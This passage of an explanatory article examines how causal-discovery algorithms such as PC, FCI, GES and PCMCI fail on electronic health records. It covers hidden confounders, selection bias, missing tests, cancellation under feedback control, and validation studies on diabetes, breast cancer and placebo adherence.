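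Dividing the record into hourly windows also hides the order of events within each hour. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 14:05, a nurse starts norepinephrine at 14:10, and the pressure recovers by 14:20. The low pressure caused the treatment, and the treatment raised the pressure, but the hourly data contain only one average blood pressure and one dose. PCMCI in its original form would test for neither effect, because both take less than one time step. PCMCI+ could report a same-time link, but it couldn't draw arrows in both directions without creating a cycle. Butler and colleagues warn that coarse sampling can make algorithms misidentify the causal structure entirely, and they cite a proof that data sampled too slowly can leave several structures equally possible.

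### Robustness tests on simulated series

Recent studies have tested these methods on simulated series with known graphs, deliberately breaking some of the methods' assumptions. The largest, *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), ran 11 methods more than 110,000 times under eight kinds of difficulty. Its simulations had 10 or 15 variables and 500 or 1,000 time points. The table gives AUROC for 10 variables with nonlinear effects and 1,000 time points. AUROC here is the chance that a method ranks a real link above a false one. CUTS+ is a neural Granger method that fills in missing values while it learns the graph.

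| Difficulty added | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | CUTS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 0.861 | 0.999 |
| Large measurement errors | 0.751 | 0.611 | 0.967 |
| Hidden common causes for about half of all pairs | 0.613 | 0.618 | 0.967 |
| 40% of values missing at random | 0.781 | 0.695 | 0.995 |
| Noise that grows and shrinks over time | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.834 |
| A mild trend and seasonal cycle | 0.795 | 0.878 | 0.492 |

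Yi and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere, but the top performer was usually a deep-learning method. This ranking may not hold for patient data, for several reasons. A thousand hourly readings would take six weeks to collect from one patient. Yi and colleagues also chose each method's settings by comparing its output with the true graph, which nobody has for real patients. In these nonlinear simulations, each hidden cause affected its two variables at the same time, so neither variable changed first, whereas temperature did in the fever example. CUTS+ is still a Granger method, so it would probably report the false link in that example.

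The failures are more relevant to hospitals. A mild trend and a repeating cycle reduced CUTS+ from near-perfect performance to chance, and patients' measurements often have both, since people recover or deteriorate and many body functions follow a daily rhythm. Hidden common causes are also normal in health records. In the linear simulations that included them, PCMCI made at least as many errors at every threshold as a graph with no links.

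More frequent measurement made the results worse. When Yi and colleagues made the time steps in the nonlinear simulation ten times shorter, PCMCI's AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.615 and CUTS+'s from 0.999 to 0.630, probably because successive readings differed too little to be informative. The 2023 survey likewise describes PCMCI as a poor fit for systems that produce little new information at each step.

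*Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) tested eight methods on nine graphs with four to eight variables, again with 1,000 time points. Six of the methods, including PCMCI and DYNOTEARS, could not accept missing values. This limit also applies to health records, because it comes from the software rather than the simulated data. Anyone who applies these six methods to laboratory tests must first fill in the missing values, as Li and Padman did for Chain-of-Influence.

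The two methods that could run were less accurate when the highest values were missing than when values were missing at random. Ferdous and Gani measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every real link and no false ones. CUTS+ scored 0.75 when a random 20% of values were missing and 0.62 when the highest values of each variable were missing. A version of LiNGAM for time series, which replaced missing values with averages, fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Gaps in hospital records also depend on the values, but the missing values are often the normal ones, because doctors are less likely to test patients who seem well. The drop in accuracy may therefore be larger or smaller in practice.

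About two-thirds of the links reported by a simple Granger test were false, even with complete data and no hidden causes. Ferdous and Gani connect this with the test's inability to separate direct effects from effects that pass through another variable.

In Ferdous and Gani's tests on complete data, DYNOTEARS had an F1 of 0.99, but a crude method that ordered same-time variables by their variance scored 0.93. After the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, DYNOTEARS fell to 0.82, barely ahead of a version of the crude method that used a random order (0.79). Yi and colleagues found no such drop for DYNOTEARS in a comparable linear test, probably because their linear simulations had only lagged effects. Time already gives the direction of those effects, so variance could add less information about it. The drop that Ferdous and Gani found is more relevant to hospital data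 with same-time effects and a mixture of units.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ITSY*, tackle irregular sampling directly. Their method, also called ITSY, assumes that each time step depends linearly on the one before:

$$X(t)=A\,X(t)+B\,X(t-1)+e(t)$$

Here $A$ holds the same-time effects, $B$ the lagged effects and $e$ the noise. Rearranging gives a prediction that doesn't need the current values, $\hat X(t)=P\,X(t-1)$ with $P=(I-A)^{-1}B$. If the last complete reading was three steps ago, ITSY applies $P$ three times. It fills each gap using its current estimate of the causal model, then improves the model by checking it against the observed values.

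The researchers tested ITSY on simulated brain scans with five or ten regions. With five regions and half the values missing, it had an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.28 for PCMCI+ and 0.12 for DYNOTEARS. With ten regions, the scores were 0.48, 0.31 and 0.05. PCMCI+ made slightly fewer total errors in three of the four comparisons, partly because it drew fewer links.

However, the gaps in ITSY's test data were random, as if a sensor had occasionally failed. Xu and colleagues did not test ITSY with hidden causes, variables measured on different schedules, or gaps that depend on the patient's condition, and they say that their results don't establish how it would perform on irregular clinical data.

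All three sets of simulations also had correct time stamps. The closest match in a hospital is a bedside monitor, which takes readings automatically at regular intervals and usually records them promptly. A graph of heart rate, breathing and oxygen from such a monitor could still contain false links because of an unrecorded illness or treatment, but the readings would be in the right order. Laboratory results and diagnosis codes may be recorded out of order, and a method that performs well on correctly timed series with gaps has not been shown to handle that problem.

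## Which assumptions do health records break, and what errors follow?

Health records break the assumptions behind causal discovery in several ways. They have unreliable time stamps, leave out common causes, cover only people who sought care, lack results for tests that nobody ordered, contain coding errors, and combine patients whose illnesses have different mechanisms. These problems can add false edges to a graph, remove true ones or reverse arrows, and collecting more records of the same kind rarely helps. Most of them have partial remedies. The hardest to detect is cancellation, in which two real effects cancel each other out and the data fit a wrong graph perfectly.

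### Hidden common causes

Surgeons are less likely to operate on frail patients, who are also more likely to die. Few records include a measure of frailty or a doctor's impression that a patient looks worse than the test results suggest. PC and GES would therefore draw an edge between surgery and survival even if neither affected the other. FCI and GFCI can draw a double-headed arrow instead, if the record also contains suitable causes of each variable.

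In practice, causal discovery methods often fail to identify variables that share a hidden cause. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network of the same name on simulated datasets to output a causal graph directly. They compared it with older methods on 14 real and partly simulated datasets with known graphs, on subjects ranging from protein signals to software systems. In one test, they deleted a random 15% of the variables from each dataset and checked whether the methods could identify the pairs that shared a deleted cause. FCI had an average F1 of 0.06 and FoundCause 0.09.

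These scores were low partly because such pairs were rare. But FCI still scored only 0.20 and FoundCause 0.15 in five partly simulated networks where the researchers deleted only variables with at least two effects. A correct FCI graph doesn't use a double-headed arrow when one of the two variables also causes the other, but leaving out those pairs raised FCI's scores only to 0.08 and 0.23.

The best remedy is to record the common cause or several proxies for it, such as walking speed, weight loss and living in a care home. An imperfect proxy removes only part of the bias, as in the hypothetical hospital whose records flagged half of the severe cases.

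### Selection into the data

Everyone in a dataset of inpatients was admitted, so the analyst has conditioned on admission without choosing to. In the invented population from the PC example, 20% of people have diabetes and 40% have hypertension, independently. Suppose a hospital admits 10% of people with either condition or both, and 2% of everyone else. Among its inpatients, 20% of those with hypertension have diabetes, compared with 56% of those without hypertension.

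PC would draw a false edge between the two conditions and, without their independence to work from, would lose all its arrows.

FCI allows for selection, but its edge marks then support weaker conclusions. A tail at kidney disease, on an edge to anaemia, would mean that kidney disease causes anaemia *or* makes people more likely to enter the dataset. Kidney disease puts people in hospital, so a doctor would learn little from the tail. When selection alone accounts for a link, the correct edge has a tail at both ends. *Causal discovery and inference in COVID-19* (Abdollahi, Rezaei Ghahroodi and Mansourian, 2026) gives the example of two unrelated symptoms that usually bring people to an emergency room only when they occur together.

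Researchers can reduce selection bias by including people who were not admitted, such as everyone registered with a group of clinics. If they know how likely each kind of person was to be admitted, they can give more weight to patients of the kinds rarely admitted. Neither approach covers people who never sought care. Patients can also drop out later. For example, a study of symptoms three months after discharge includes only those who survived and could be reached.

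### Tests that nobody ordered

Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen. Suppose a hospital measures it only in patients who look ill. Of 1,000 patients, 150 have a lactate of 6 mmol/L, and 40% of them die. Another 150 have a lactate of 2, and 10% of them die. The other 700 go untested, and 2% of them die. Many causal discovery programs can't handle missing values, so an analyst might fill them in with the average of the measured values, which is 4. A lactate of 4 would then look much safer than a lactate of 2. Dropping the untested patients would avoid this error, but it would be another form of selection, because only patients who looked ill would remain.

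Blöbaum and colleagues measured how much missing values reduce the accuracy of causal discovery. They removed 10% or 30% of the values from about half of the variables in each of their 14 datasets, either at random or with a probability that depended on the same patient's or system's other values, which were all recorded. They then filled the gaps with averages and ran PC, FCI and GES. The table gives the average F1 for directed edges.

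| Method | Complete data | Random gaps, 10% | Random gaps, 30% | Dependent gaps, 10% | Dependent gaps, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC (0.05 level) | 0.451 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.332 | 0.341 |
| FCI | 0.463 | 0.418 | 0.402 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| GES | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.445 | 0.380 | 0.380 (13 datasets) |

At the 10% level, the researchers removed only about 5% of all the values in a complete dataset, but with dependent gaps, the scores for PC and GES fell by about a quarter and those for FCI by about a fifth. Scores were not consistently worse at the 30% level. The researchers drew the gaps only once for each setting, and in different variables at the two levels, so small differences between columns mean little.

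Filling gaps with averages probably caused part of the drop in scores. CDFM, a neural network that can accept missing values directly, scored 0.462 with 30% dependent gaps left unfilled and 0.379 when the researchers filled them with averages. But FoundCause also accepts missing values, and its score fell from 0.531 to 0.341, so accepting them doesn't guarantee good results.

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the patient's other data. It would probably have worked better than filling gaps with averages, but Blöbaum and colleagues didn't test it. Its standard form assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on the recorded data. That was true in these experiments but often isn't in a hospital, where a doctor may skip a test because the patient looks well. The gap then depends on something that nobody recorded, and perhaps on the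 missing value itself. Analysts can also add a variable for whether anyone ordered the test. This keeps information about the doctor's concern, although an edge from that variable describes care rather than disease.

### Measurement and coding errors

Conditioning on an inaccurately recorded variable blocks only part of the association that passes through the true variable. In the PC example, diabetes affects anaemia only through kidney disease, so the two are independent given kidney disease. If hospital coders miss half of kidney disease cases, however, then among people without a kidney code, 14.9% of those with diabetes have anaemia, compared with 11.4% of those without. The difference arises because uncoded kidney disease is more common in the people with diabetes.

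With 10,000 patients, PC would usually detect this difference and keep a false edge between diabetes and anaemia, and it would usually keep one between hypertension and anaemia for the same reason. The finished graph would show both conditions causing anaemia directly, but it would not show the direction of the true arrow from kidney disease to anaemia.

Errors can also connect variables that have little to do with each other. Abdollahi and colleagues report that 38% of their COVID-19 patients had taken azathioprine, an immunosuppressant, before admission, but only 5% were immunocompromised and 4% had an autoimmune disease. Most of the other listed drugs have similar figures, between 38% and 44%. Patients with no medication history were probably counted as users of every drug, which would make all the drugs appear associated. The study's graph of patients at admission does link some medications,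 and the researchers suggest that doctors commonly prescribe them together.

Analysts can reduce coding errors by defining a disease from several kinds of entry, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values and prescriptions. This doesn't establish when the disease began. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *A novel method for causal structure discovery from EHR data* that billing codes don't distinguish new disease from old.

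### Variables computed from one another

Defining a variable by combining others can also create a problem, because the others then determine its value. Laboratories calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, from creatinine, age and sex. Among patients of the same age and sex, eGFR and creatinine therefore carry the same information.

Suppose poor kidney function lowers haemoglobin in these patients, so that creatinine and eGFR are both associated with it. Once PC conditions on either measurement, the other provides no further information about haemoglobin, so PC deletes the edges between haemoglobin and both measurements. The graph then shows no connection between haemoglobin and kidney function. If the program tests only for linear relationships, it may keep one of the edges, but which one will depend on which measurement's relationship with haemoglobin is closer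 to linear.

*TCD-Arena* (2026), a set of robustness tests for time-series methods, lists such deterministic relationships among the ways to violate causal faithfulness, but leaves tests of them to future versions. Analysts can keep one variable from each related set, but they need to know how every variable was made, and health records contain many calculated values, including body mass index, mean arterial pressure and severity scores. Keeping eGFR instead of creatinine also changes what an edge means, since an arrow from age to eGFR would be partly arithmetic because age is in the formula.

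### Feedback between illness and treatment

Doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is low, and the drugs raise it. A graph without cycles can't show both effects if each variable has only one node, such as its average over a hospital stay.

The association between the averages can be badly misleading. Suppose each unit of the drug raises blood pressure by 0.5 units, and doctors add 2 units of the drug for every unit that the pressure falls. If the other influences on dose and pressure vary equally, then dose and pressure have a correlation of −0.6 once both have settled, as if the drug lowered blood pressure. If the other influences on dose had twice the standard deviation of those on pressure, the correlation would be zero and PC would delete the edge between dose and pressure.

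Analysts can separate the two effects by giving each variable a node at each time, so that pressure affects the next dose and the dose affects the next pressure. This works only if measurements are more frequent than treatment decisions. Some discovery methods allow cycles, but an edge in their output doesn't give the size of either effect.

### Mixed groups of patients

PC, FCI and GES also assume that the same graph applies to every patient. Suppose two symptoms are unrelated among younger patients and among older ones, but both are more common in the older group. They will be associated in the combined data, because age group acts as a common cause. Analysts can condition on groups they know about, but not on unknown ones, such as disease subtypes that nobody has identified.

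Abdollahi and colleagues adapted Causal Inference over Mixtures (CIM), a method designed for this problem, to handle data with both categories and measurements. They applied it to data from 1,937 patients admitted to a hospital in Isfahan, Iran, early in the pandemic. The data included symptoms at admission and at 1, 4 and 12 weeks after discharge, laboratory results, and the total dose of each drug.

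CIM assumes that different patients' data may come from different acyclic graphs. It infers relationships in a combined graph, which can contain cycles, without working out which original graph applies to which patient. An arrow may therefore apply to only some patients, and the output doesn't identify them. A path in the combined graph can even join arrows from different groups, in which case the whole path doesn't apply to any patient.

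The researchers kept edges that appeared in at least 80% of 50 subsamples. Many were unsurprising, such as an arrow from cough at admission to cough a week after discharge. The graph also had a double-headed arrow between the antibiotic ceftriaxone and death, which, taken literally, means that ceftriaxone doesn't affect the risk of death. The researchers still estimated an effect, and found that higher total doses were associated with fewer deaths even after they adjusted for severity.

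Patients who died early had less time to build up a large total dose of ceftriaxone. This alone could make the drug look protective, so the researchers don't conclude that it saved lives. They also examined three links between a drug and a later symptom, and none remained significant after they adjusted for how likely each patient was to receive a given dose. They describe their results as hypotheses to test.

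In simulations, CIM was more accurate than PC, FCI and two other methods, with and without hidden causes and selection. But the simulated patients came from the kind of mixture CIM assumes, so its advantage may be smaller in real hospital data.

### When two effects cancel

Causal faithfulness rules out effects that cancel, but good medical care can produce them. Suppose that $S$ is the severity of a patient's illness, $V$ is the dose of a vasopressor and $B$ is blood pressure, each measured as a difference from the average:

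$$V=2S+e,\qquad B=-S+0.5V+u$$

The term $e$ represents other influences on the dose, and $u$ represents other influences on blood pressure. Severity, $e$ and $u$ are independent of one another, and each has a variance of 1. Each extra unit of severity directly lowers blood pressure by 1. It also leads doctors to give 2 more units of the drug, which raise blood pressure by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $B=0.5e+u$, which doesn't contain severity.

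| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and dose | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Dose and blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Severity and blood pressure | 0 | −0.41 |

In its first round of tests, PC finds that severity and blood pressure are independent, so it deletes the edge between them and stores an empty separating set. The other two edges survive every test, which leaves $S$–$V$–$B$. Since $V$ is not in the separating set, PC makes it a collider and draws $S\rightarrow V\leftarrow B$. According to this graph, blood pressure affects the dose but not the reverse, so a doctor who relied on it would see no reason to give the drug.

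FCI puts the same arrowhead at the dose, so it also rules out an effect of the drug on blood pressure. With enough data, GES chooses the same wrong graph as PC, because that graph fits as well as the true one with one fewer parameter. The wrong graph accounts for every dependence and independence among the three variables, so no independence test or standard score could reveal the error.

Spirtes and colleagues' proof that exact cancellation has probability zero gives little reassurance here, because doctors choose the strength of one effect in response to the others. To keep every patient's blood pressure near 65 mmHg, they have to give sicker patients just enough extra drug to offset the extra severity. The better they adjust the dose, the more nearly the two effects cancel.

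Healthy kidneys excrete more potassium when a person eats more of it, so dietary potassium may have little correlation with blood potassium, even though eating it adds to the blood's supply. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that this is typical of control systems, which hold a variable steady against disturbances. In these systems, variables with a strong causal connection can have correlations indistinguishable from zero, and variables with no direct connection can be highly correlated. These patterns persist when the system's parameters change, so they don't depend on a coincidence.

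*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) also argues that stabilising pathways in nature lead algorithms to remove real causal links. It proposes relying on experiments that set a variable to a chosen value, and shows that these can identify the causal graph under an assumption that permits cancellation. Randomising vasopressor doses would reveal the drug's effect in this example, but ordinary health records don't contain such experiments.

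### Why a large sample is no guarantee

The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. In the next table, only the dose doctors give per unit of severity varies. The drug's effect on blood pressure is 0.5 in every row.

| Extra dose per unit of severity | Correlation of severity and blood pressure | Patients needed for an even chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.22 | 80 |
| 1.8 | −0.09 | 480 |
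| 1.98 | −0.009 | 48,000 |
| 1.998 | −0.0009 | 4.8 million |

PC reverses the drug's arrow if it misses the correlation, and leaves all three edges in place without directions if it detects it. A larger sample can therefore remove the wrong arrow without establishing the right one. However many patients there are, a dose close enough to 2 would still make PC reverse the arrow.

*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) proves that the problem is general. Scheines and Spirtes, who co-wrote the paper, had helped develop the methods it criticizes. The proof distinguishes two guarantees. A method is *pointwise consistent* if, for any causal system, its chance of error approaches zero as the sample grows. The sample size needed for a given accuracy may depend on the system, and researchers don't know the system in advance. A method is *uniformly consistent*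 if researchers can name a sample size that keeps the chance of error low in every system the assumptions allow, except those where the effect is very close to the value being tested.

PC and FCI have the first guarantee under their assumptions. Robins and colleagues prove that neither they nor any other method can have the second in two common situations:

- **Common causes may be missing.** This applies even if the order of events is known. In one example, a hidden variable increases smoking by 0.9 units and reduces disease by 0.8. It completely hides a harmful effect of smoking of 0.72.
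- **The order of events is unknown.** This applies even if no common causes are missing. Their example has the same form as the graph of diabetes, hypertension, kidney disease and anaemia. For any sample size, there is another system in which the last arrow points the other way and the data look practically the same.

Researchers therefore can't calculate a confidence interval for the causal effect that is valid and reliably narrows as the data grow. For linear models with normally distributed variables, the proof also covers studies that measure any number of additional variables. The problem affects independence tests, scores such as BIC, and common practices such as dropping variables with small coefficients from a regression.

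Randomisation restores the guarantee. Knowing the order of events and measuring every common cause also restores it, provided those causes take only a few values. If the common causes are continuous, researchers need further assumptions about how smoothly these causes affect the treatment or the outcome.

This is a worst-case result, and near-cancellation might be rare. Robins and colleagues accept that if a researcher assigns a fixed, smooth probability distribution to the strengths of the effects, near-cancellations matter less as the sample grows. But the result also depends on the probability that there is no hidden confounding, which is usually very low for treatments in ordinary health records. If it is very low relative to the sample size, a Bayesian analysis stays undecided.

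### How demanding is strong faithfulness?

One response is to make a stronger assumption, **strong faithfulness**, under which every correlation and partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero has an absolute value greater than some positive number $\lambda$. This excludes near-cancellations as well as exact ones. Zhang (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, shows that under assumptions of this kind, the usual algorithms, in some cases with modifications, are uniformly consistent even when the order of events is unknown.

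Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, examined how often the assumption would hold. They generated random linear systems, drawing the strength of each effect uniformly from between −1 and 1. The table gives their results for small, sparse graphs of ten variables with an average of two neighbours each. The last column gives the sample size at which a correlation of size $\lambda$ has an even chance of being significant at the 0.05 level.

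| $\lambda$ | Systems that violate strong faithfulness | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | 380 |
| 0.01 | About 90% | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70% | 3.8 million |

Violations became more common as the number of variables or edges increased. Strong effects prevented many of them when only one route connected any two variables. With several routes, as there are from severity to blood pressure, even strong effects could cancel each other out.

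Ten variables have 11,520 correlations and partial correlations, and a single one that is too small counts as a violation, even if PC would never test it. So these figures don't mean that PC would get 90% of graphs badly wrong. Uhler and colleagues therefore also checked a narrower condition, which covers only pairs with a true edge and conditioning sets of the sizes PC might use. Systems violated it only slightly less often.

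The results also depend on how the researchers drew the effects, with violations becoming more common if more effects are near zero and less common if more are near −1 or 1. Real effects in medicine aren't drawn at random, and near-cancellation is probably more common than in these simulations where doctors adjust treatment towards a target. The study makes strong faithfulness hard to defend as a routine assumption for health records.

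*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) proposes a weaker condition. The drawback, as Uhler and colleagues note, is that the method must sometimes return "undecidable". For clinical use this is arguably an advantage, because leaving an edge undecided is safer than giving it the wrong direction.

Researchers can also use sensitivity analysis, which Robins and colleagues list among the options for observational studies. It calculates how the estimated effect would change with the amount of hidden confounding. A doctor can then judge whether a plausible amount could reverse the conclusion, though the analysis can't establish whether such confounding exists.

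A reliable order of events can solve the problem in the vasopressor example. If severity comes before the dose and the dose before blood pressure, an analyst can test each possible effect while conditioning on all other earlier variables. The relevant partial correlations, −0.41 and 0.45, are easy to detect, and the estimated effect of the drug is 0.5, the correct value.

Even with the same order, PC would still delete the edge between severity and blood pressure after its first test. The graph would then be $S\rightarrow V\rightarrow B$, with no common cause of dose and blood pressure to adjust for. An analyst who trusted this graph would estimate the drug's effect at 0.1, a fifth of its real size. The estimate would also be 0.1 if nobody had recorded severity, and in that case knowing the order of events wouldn't correct it.

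## How accurate are causal graphs learned from health data?

Causal discovery often recovers links that doctors already know, but few medical studies check the rest of the graph. In the clearest test against a known effect, the variables that researchers chose with help from four algorithms left more bias than those that experts chose. Background knowledge can improve a graph considerably, though some software handles even correct knowledge badly. Language models are a promising source of this knowledge, but they may only reproduce what the medical literature already assumes.

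### What medical studies check

*Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research* (Kuang, 2026) reviewed 72 studies, 46 of them published since 2023. Constraint-based methods appeared in 38 studies, score-based methods in 19 and hybrids such as GFCI in 14. FCI and GFCI were the most common algorithms, with ten studies each, followed by PC with nine.

The review's table lists the validation method as "None reported" for 50 of its 72 studies. Of the other 22, ten had experts review the graph, seven tested its stability, six ran another statistical check and four used a second dataset (some did more than one of these). The studies probably did somewhat more validation than the table shows. For example, the table lists only a second dataset for a 2021 diabetes study, although that study also tested stability and compared its graph with clinical trials. Twenty-seven of the studies didn't name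 their software, which makes their graphs hard to reproduce.

Unmeasured confounding was the most common problem, noted for 32 studies (44.4%). The other studies may well have had it too, since few health datasets include every common cause of their variables. Only the diabetes study aimed to support clinical decisions.

Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of causal discovery in general. They argue that researchers produce new algorithms quickly but still evaluate them on toy datasets with simple measures. This leaves hospitals with little guidance. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery*, write that potential users in healthcare face many competing algorithms with no clear best choice.

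### What each check can show

| Check | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap stability | The arrow doesn't depend on which patients happened to be in the sample | Any bias that affects the whole dataset |
| Expert review | The arrow fits current medical knowledge | Mistakes that experts share |
| Second dataset | The arrow isn't peculiar to one hospital | Biases common to both places |
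| Known effect | The graph leads to the right answer for that effect | Errors elsewhere in the graph |
| Random guessing | The graph's score is better than chance | Whether the graph is good enough to use |

In a bootstrap test, a program randomly resamples the dataset, repeating some patients and leaving others out, and builds a new graph from each sample, often hundreds of times. This measures the effect of chance but not of confounding. In the earlier example, unrecorded frailty gave two otherwise unrelated laboratory values a correlation of 0.01. With 400,000 patients, the resulting false edge would appear in almost every bootstrap graph.

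Expert review can be too lenient, because a specialist who sees an arrow can often think of a reason for it. The review would be stronger if the experts judged the algorithm's arrows mixed with invented ones, without knowing which were which.

Comparison with random guessing requires a reference graph. Suppose this graph has $E$ arrows among $n$ variables. There are $n(n-1)$ possible arrows, so someone who draws $E$ of them at random can expect an F1 of

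$$\frac{E}{n(n-1)}$$

The F1 expected by chance is 0.25 for a graph with five variables and five arrows, but 0.02 for one with 50 variables and 50 arrows. An F1 of 0.25 is therefore no better than chance for the small graph but well above it for the large one.

### Diabetes records from two health systems

The diabetes study by Shen and colleagues (2021) is among the most thorough tests of causal discovery on ordinary health records. They chose type 2 diabetes because many trials have investigated its causes and complications. Their main dataset covered 57,332 Mayo Clinic patients.

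To reduce the effect of unreliable dates, they divided the records into two two-year windows. A condition was "pre-existing" if a patient had it in or before the first window, and "incident" if it appeared only in the second. To find the order of diabetes and kidney failure, for example, they took all patients who had both in the second window. If kidney failure was significantly more likely than diabetes to be incident, they concluded that diabetes generally comes first. A diagnosis code entered a few months late usually doesn't affect this comparison.

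Their search method adds whichever edge most improves the BIC score, but only in the direction that this order allows. They compared it with FGES on both the original and the transformed data:

| Method | Edges in at least half of 1,000 bootstraps | Edges with an unstable direction | Precision | Recall of effects shown in trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGES, original data | 125 | 45% | 0.294 | 1.000 |
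| FGES, transformed data | 75 | 24% | 0.549 | 1.000 |
| New method, transformed data | 64 | 0% | 0.838 | 0.947 |

Preparing the data differently nearly doubled the precision of FGES, so preparation can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. The new method's arrow directions are stable partly because it can't draw an arrow backward in time.

The precision figures are weaker evidence of causation than they look. Shen and colleagues counted an edge as correct if earlier research had documented an association between the two conditions, unless a trial had shown no causal effect. They found trial evidence against only 18 relationships. An edge due to confounding could therefore count as correct, so the precision of 0.838 mostly measures how often the graph's edges match known associations.

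Recall was measured against stronger evidence, 19 causal relationships that trials had confirmed. The new method found all but one. But a graph with many edges can easily have high recall. FGES had perfect recall on the original data, even though most of its edges had no support.

Shen and colleagues then applied their method to 79,486 patients at M Health Fairview, another Minnesota health system. Of the 74 edges that appeared at either health system, 60 (81%) appeared at both. Half of the 14 differences reflected local policies. For example, an edge from high fasting glucose to a diabetes diagnosis appeared in every bootstrap run on Mayo data but in none on Fairview data, because Fairview doctors relied on a different blood sugar test.

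Another arrow, from cholesterol treatment to coronary artery disease, appeared in 74% of Fairview's bootstraps and none of Mayo's. Shen and colleagues explain that high LDL cholesterol leads to both the treatment and the disease, which is confounding by indication. A study using only Fairview's data could have reported the arrow as a fairly stable finding. Both systems serve mostly white patients in the same state, so even results that agree between them may not hold elsewhere.

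In 2020, the same group had already compared FCI and FGES, with and without background knowledge, against an accepted causal graph of Alzheimer's disease. Shen and colleagues built on FGES because it had done better than the other methods they tried. An accepted graph is a reasonable standard for a well-studied disease, but a correct new discovery would count as an error.

### Breast cancer records and the timing of care

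A much larger study shows how an arrow can be stable, and in a sense correct, but still mislead a doctor. In *Learning interpretable causal networks from very large datasets*, Ribeiro-Dantas, Li and colleagues (2024) applied their constraint-based method, iMIIC, to data on 396,179 American breast cancer patients from SEER, a cancer registry programme that covers about 35% of the US population. The resulting graph had 51 variables and 280 edges.

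iMIIC uses cautious rules for directing edges, and it labels a cause "genuine" only if it can rule out a hidden common cause. On simulated data that resembled the registry, with 10,000 records, 92% of its directions were correct, compared with about 75% for conservative PC. It also found more of the true directions.

Ribeiro-Dantas and colleagues checked the graph learned from real data against medical knowledge, including trial results and the usual order of cancer care. They judged about 90% of the causal arrows correct, another 8% plausible and 2% wrong. With the method's older rules for choosing arrow directions, about 15% were wrong. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of their own graph and on what they accepted as a correct arrow.

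One arrow runs from vital status (alive or dead at the end of the study) to radiotherapy. Of the patients who were alive, 51% had received radiotherapy, compared with 27% of those who had died. The researchers explain that some patients died within a few months of diagnosis, before they could start radiotherapy. Death did prevent treatment in these cases, but a doctor would want to know whether radiotherapy prevents death.

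The arrow appeared in the full dataset and in three separate samples of 100,000 patients, so a stability test would not have flagged it. Its strange direction alerted the researchers to immortal time bias. Patients have to live long enough to receive a treatment, which makes the treatment look more beneficial than it is.

Another "genuine" arrow runs from surgery to tumour type. Pathologists can describe a tumour more precisely once they have the removed tissue, so surgery changes the recorded type but not the actual one. The arrow correctly describes how the record came about, but it would be wrong to read it as a biological effect.

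Some links reflected where patients lived. Insurance and radiotherapy were each associated with local family income in one direction and with the local cost of living in the other. The researchers traced this to Los Angeles County, which had about 10% of the patients, below-average incomes and high living costs. There, 32.6% of patients had radiotherapy, compared with 50% elsewhere, although under-reporting may explain part of the gap.

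### A known effect of zero

The Coronary Drug Project provides a more direct test, because researchers are confident about the size of one causal effect. In 1980, its investigators reported that participants who took their *placebo* pills regularly were much less likely to die within five years than those who often missed them. *The Enigma of Placebo Adherence and Health Outcomes* notes that three later cardiovascular trials found similar differences, with mortality 46% to 76% lower.

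A placebo has no active ingredient, so taking it more regularly should have little or no effect on survival. People who take their pills reliably probably differ from other people in their health and habits. Adjusting properly for these differences should remove the apparent survival benefit, so any benefit that remains is bias.

Gururaghavendran and Murray (2025), in *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, used this to test causal discovery as a novice might use it. They gave four algorithms the placebo group's data, including 39 characteristics measured at the start of the trial, adherence and death. The algorithms were PC, FCI, FGES and GRaSP, which searches over possible orderings of the variables. They used each graph to identify an adjustment set, the variables an analyst should control for, and then estimated the effect of adherence on death.

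They varied the settings as well as the algorithm. Significance levels ranged from 0.001 to 0.20. Some runs had no background knowledge, some had three tiers (characteristics, then adherence, then death), and others also put age and race in their own tier before the other characteristics. Altogether, the 17 set-ups produced 15 adjustment sets.

The adjustment sets varied widely, and only about half of the resulting analyses were compatible with an effect of zero. The researchers could tell which analyses had failed because they knew the true effect in this trial. A researcher who tried one algorithm with one group of settings in an ordinary study would not know the true effect, and so could not tell whether the analysis had failed.

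Turning the graphs into adjustment sets also required a judgement call. Gururaghavendran and Murray built 100 bootstrap graphs for each ensemble, but the combined graphs often contained cycles. This can happen even if every individual graph is acyclic. Suppose a third of the graphs contain A → B → C, a third contain B → C → A, and a third contain C → A → B. Then A → B, B → C and C → A each appear in two-thirds of the graphs, and together they form a cycle.

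The standard rules for choosing adjustment variables don't work on a graph with cycles, so the researchers selected every characteristic that appeared as a possible cause of adherence or death in at least one bootstrap graph. This rule is so inclusive that a characteristic with only a 3% chance of appearing as a possible cause in each graph would have a 95% chance of being selected.

### How the experts' graphs did

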